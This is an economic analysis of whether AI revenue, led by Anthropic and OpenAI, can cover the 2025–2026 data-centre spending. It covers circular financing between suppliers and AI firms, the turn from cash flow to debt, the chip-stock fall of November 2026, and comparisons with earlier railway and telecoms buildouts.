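Global Rift reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and almost $17 billion in the third quarter. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. *Dead Load*, a sceptical analysis by former Morgan Stanley portfolio manager Rastogi (2026), puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, which brings the total for the two companies to roughly $118 billion.

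That money already has to pay for data centres built in earlier years, so most of the $284 billion would have to come on top of it. Anthropic and OpenAI would not have to earn it all, because Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products and other businesses rent computing power directly. Meta uses AI to choose posts and sell advertising, but doesn't report that benefit as AI revenue. The calculation therefore shows roughly how much revenue must grow to pay for the 2026 spending, but it can't show exactly how much of that spending revenue would cover.

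Rastogi reaches a much larger number by updating a 2024 calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn took Nvidia's data-centre sales, doubled them to get the full cost of the data centres, and doubled them again so that the users could earn a margin. The 2026 plans already include the full cost, so Rastogi doubles $700 billion once and concludes that AI needs about $1.4 trillion of revenue a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about 8% of that.

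The main difference is that Cahn's method requires customers to pay back a year's capex in one year. This is too harsh on a single year's spending, because chips last longer than a year. It would be about right if the four companies kept spending $700 billion every year, because after five years, with a five-year life, they would be writing off $700 billion annually. Cahn's method therefore tests whether spending at this rate can continue, while the table above tests whether one year's spending can pay for itself.

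### How the same dollar appears twice

AI companies, cloud companies and chip makers buy from one another, so adding up their revenue overstates how much outside customers pay. In this invented example, a law firm pays an AI company $100. The AI company spends $58 of that on computing from a cloud company, which spends $40 on chips. In the second column, the cloud company also invests $30 in the AI company, which spends the money on more computing.

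| | Customer's money only | With the cloud company's investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's revenue | $100 | $100 |
| Cloud company's revenue | $58 | $88 |
| Chip maker's revenue | $40 | $40 |
| Total of reported revenue | $198 | $228 |
| **Paid by the final customer** | **$100** | **$100** |

Every company in the example keeps honest accounts. The first column double-counts the law firm's money as it passes down the chain. In the second column, $30 of the cloud company's revenue started as its own cash.

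Several of Anthropic's suppliers have invested in it or helped it borrow. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* finds in Amazon's filings that Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025, has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and agreed to a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power. A company set up for the purpose bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic could not pay the rent on the chips, Broadcom could face a loss like Lucent's when Winstar failed.

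A minority of the spending is circular. Anthropic has promised to spend about $110 billion with Amazon, according to Global Rift, and Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic would cover 7% of that. Customers or other investors must supply the rest.

A supplier's investments can also raise its profits without any sale to a customer. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 include a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares. That is more than Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion over the twelve months to September.

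Another overlap comes from sales through a partner. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's software through a cloud company, which keeps $20 (invented figures). Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost if it counts as the seller, but only $80 of revenue if it counts as a supplier to the cloud company. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would examine this choice closely. Two AI companies that chose differently could report different revenue from identical sales, so analysts cannot safely add their figures together.

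### Covered today, committed for tomorrow

The most favourable estimate comes from Exponential View, where Warren and Gildea calculate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They also estimate that revenue must grow 64% a year to cover the cost of the centres companies have committed to for the next two years.

Infrastructure revenue is the money that data-centre owners receive, and part of it comes from AI companies spending investors' money. OpenAI, for example, used up $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global Rift. Revenue from final customers covers the cost of today's centres as long as investors supply no more than about 30% of infrastructure revenue (143% × 0.7 ≈ 100%).

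Together, the two estimates imply that costs will rise quickly. If the yearly cost of today's centres is indexed to 100, revenue is 143, and two years of 64% growth would take it to 385. If that is just enough to cover the yearly cost by then, the cost will have almost quadrupled.

| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 143 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 242 | 0.63 |
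| 40% | 280 | 0.73 |
| 64% | 385 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 572 | 1.49 |

Even growth of 40% a year would leave coverage slightly below the railways' 1851 level of 0.77.

Warren and Gildea point out that builders can still reduce the cost by cutting chip orders that suppliers have not yet delivered. If they cancelled a quarter of the planned increase, the yearly cost would rise to about 313 instead of 385, and growth of 48% a year would be enough. Railway companies in the late 1840s had less room to cut, because half a line between two towns earned very little, whereas a builder can open half the planned data centres and rent out all of them. Cancellations would shift the loss to chip makers and construction firms, whose own investors are counting on the orders.

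### From cash flow to debt

Until recently the largest companies paid for their data centres from profits on advertising, software and cloud services. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin published in January 2026, describes a shift from cash flow to debt. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capex at the four largest spenders and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. Global Rift cites a slightly lower estimate by the investment firm PIMCO that capex will take about 94% of operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023.

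In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four largest spenders spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Alphabet generated $42 billion and spent $51 billion, Amazon generated $42 billion and spent $77 billion, and Meta fell short by about $2 billion. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, partly because it could not build as fast as it had planned. The four companies and Oracle have borrowed $326 billion this year, three times last year's total.

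Rastogi counts what the four have promised to pay as well as what they have spent. The total includes leases that have not started, purchase commitments and long-term debt, and anyone can calculate it from company filings.

| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | About $400 billion | About $3.1 trillion |
| Yearly operating cash flow | $345 billion | $677 billion |
| **Years of cash flow needed** | **1.2** | **4.6** |

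Meta's ratio is 6.7 and Amazon's is 2.6. The ratio overstates the immediate strain because it compares payments due over many years with one year's cash. Rastogi accepts that none of the four companies is close to default. But the commitments resemble calls on partly paid railway shares, because the companies will owe the money whether or not demand arrives.

Some obligations are harder to see. In 2025 Meta moved Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana, into a joint venture and kept only 20% of it. The venture sold $27 billion of bonds. Meta's initial lease on the site is for four years, but it guarantees the site's value for sixteen. The debt is therefore on another company's books, while Meta carries much of the risk.

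Lenders are also more exposed than the overall split between equity and debt indicates. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a projection that investors will supply about 60% of the money for the buildout as equity and 40% as debt. But big technology companies tend to buy chips with their own cash, so the debt is concentrated in buildings and power supply, where it often reaches 70% to 80% of the cost. This helps lenders in one way, because buildings keep their value longer than chips. Some companies have begun to borrow against chips too. Banks have long lent against aircraft in a similar way, but chips become obsolete much sooner.

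Weaker builders already pay far more to borrow. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) gives the example of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Most of its debt costs about 7%, because creditworthy customers have signed contracts for the capacity. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, which fund centres it has yet to build, now want 15% to 16%. In October, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a chance of over 60% that it would default within five years.

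On the assumptions above, a $1 billion data centre with five-year chips has about $150 million of depreciation and $47 million of running costs a year. By the coverage formula, it needs $267 million of annual revenue if its capital costs 7%. If its capital costs 15%, it needs $347 million, or 30% more, for the same computing power. If competition holds the rent at $300 million a year, an owner paying 7% makes a profit and one paying 15% loses money.

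Lending also became scarcer in the autumn. Rike and Buchanan report that companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. Monthly totals vary a lot, so one low month is weak evidence. But the largest companies have also turned to selling shares. Alphabet raised about $62 billion this way in the first nine months of 2026, and Meta is selling up to $97.5 billion.

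### The fall of 5 November 2026

The main index of American chip companies lost 12.25% soon afterwards, on Thursday 5 November, and International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) lists double-digit losses among large chip makers and equipment suppliers. Rastogi notes that it was the index's worst day since March 2020 and left it more than a third below its June peak. That fall from the peak is close to, but short of, the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash.

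*Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq lost $2.3 trillion of value although nobody had announced bad news. Taiwan's share index, which depends heavily on chip makers, had a record fall in points. *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (Irish Times, 2026) attributes the Taiwanese fall to uncertainty over American data-centre policy after the midterm elections.

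Anthropic's quarterly revenue had just reached a record, so the fall was not evidence that customers had stopped paying. Two weeks later, the company's shares ended their first trading day 17% above the offer price, which valued it at about $1.76 trillion. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the chip index climbed back above 10,000 on 3 December, then lost 6.4% the next day.

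Share prices can still affect coverage indirectly. When companies pay for construction by selling shares and bonds, lower prices raise the cost of capital and therefore the revenue they need. Rastogi argues that this makes the boom more fragile than it was when cash flow paid for everything. Deutsche Bank's analysts thought lending was unlikely to tighten soon, but September's drop in borrowing and the 15% rates for weaker builders are reasons to doubt that, at least for those builders.

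### Investment as a share of the economy

Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft projects $10.3 trillion of American investment in AI data centres, power and computing equipment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP. The table compares this with earlier American buildouts. The figures for railways and telecoms also come from the September draft, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), and those for electrification and highways come from the March draft.

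| American buildout | Years | Average yearly investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

The comparison is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. In March the same author put telecoms at 0.8% and AI at 2.8%. The AI figure rose by almost a third in six months, and the later draft includes spending on projects that will open after 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh said in October that the historical figures were calculated on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock.

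That omission matters a lot because computing equipment, roughly the data-centre equivalent of locomotives and carriages, makes up two-thirds of the AI total. The remaining projected investment, in buildings and power supply, is about 1.2% of GDP, around half the railway figure. If both totals included equipment, AI might still be the larger buildout, but its lead would be smaller than the table implies.

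The AI row is also a forecast, whereas the others describe completed spending. It assumes that builders will finish about 183 gigawatts by 2032 and about 117 more later, and will never complete 227 gigawatts of planned capacity. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted an estimate by the investment firm Apollo that the largest companies would spend $646 billion in 2026, or about 2% of American GDP. Spending of $740 billion would be about 2.3%, although part of the money goes to data centres abroad. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a paper's forecast that five companies will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, equal to about 19% of all private investment in American buildings, equipment and software.

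Epoch AI, a research group, uses official statistics on data-centre construction instead of company plans. It counts only the computer spending above the earlier trend, then adds its own estimate for networking equipment. This removes much of the computer buying that would have happened without AI, but the result depends on where the analyst thinks the old trend was heading.

A buildout's share of GDP is a better guide to how much its failure would harm the wider economy than to whether its investors will lose money. American telecoms investors lost heavily on a buildout much smaller than the railways, while Britain's railway boom of the 1830s was profitable and peaked at 2.0% of national output.

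### The two cases, and what would refute them

The case that revenue will pay for the buildout rests mainly on demand. Customers already cover the cost of the centres in service, and Anthropic earned about three and a half times as much in one quarter of 2026 as in the whole of the previous year. Of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months, $94 billion came from accounting changes in the value of notes and similar instruments, which cost the company more as its value rises. Its operating loss was only $1.26 billion. The biggest builders also have other profitable businesses, which Global Crossing and the railway companies of the 1840s did not. They can slow construction, cancel undelivered chips and survive a bad year.

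The case against is that the costs are fixed while the revenue can disappear. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over about a decade and cannot cancel roughly 80% of it. Global Rift cites a later estimate that puts its total commitments at $895 billion, with about half due by 2030. That would average around $110 billion a year over four years, well above its current revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Nearly a quarter of its revenue comes from two of them.

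Price cuts could also hold down revenue. Telecoms traffic doubled each year around 2000, but revenue from it fell because fibre companies had to cut prices steeply. If AI companies compete in the same way, use of AI could double while revenue stays flat. Anthropic's falling ratio of revenue to computing costs is a small sign of pressure, though the evidence covers only one quarter, which included unusually expensive short-term computing.

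Investors have also paid for a lot of future growth. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%. The company's value had almost doubled by the end of its first trading day. If the required revenue rose in proportion, it is now about $630 billion to $820 billion. Anthropic could therefore pay for all its computing and still disappoint people who bought its shares in November.

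Most of the centres in Warren and Gildea's estimate should be open by the end of 2028, so the two cases predict different figures. Only the 64% growth rate in the table below comes from their work, and the other thresholds are rough.

| Figure | Latest | Would count against the optimists | Would count against the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI infrastructure revenue | 64% a year needed | Below 50% in both 2027 and 2028, with building on schedule | Above 64% in both years, with building on schedule |
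| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Almost $17 billion | Below $30 billion in the third quarter of 2028 | Above $46 billion in the third quarter of 2028 |
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing | $1.72 | Below $1.30 for a year | Above $2.00 for a year |
| Cash left after capex at the four big spenders | Negative at three | Still negative at three in late 2028 | Positive at all four without large cuts in building |
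| Borrowing cost for weaker builders | 15% to 16% | Several defaults, with no buyer paying full value | Below 10% |
| Chips bought in 2023 | Three years old | Owners retire them or write them off early | Still earning more than they cost to run at five years |

The $46 billion is $17 billion growing at 64% a year for two years. Anthropic could miss it by losing customers to a rival, so the industry-wide growth rate is the better test. Meeting the growth target counts against the sceptics only if construction stays on schedule, because cancelling data centres would make the target easier to meet.

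Outsiders can follow bond prices daily and the revenue, capex and cash flow of listed companies every quarter. Anthropic now has to publish these quarterly figures too. The working life of chips is much harder to check, because owners choose the depreciation period and rental contracts are mostly private. A company that assumes its chips will last eight years when they last five will report healthy profits until it has to replace them, as New York's plank-road companies did.
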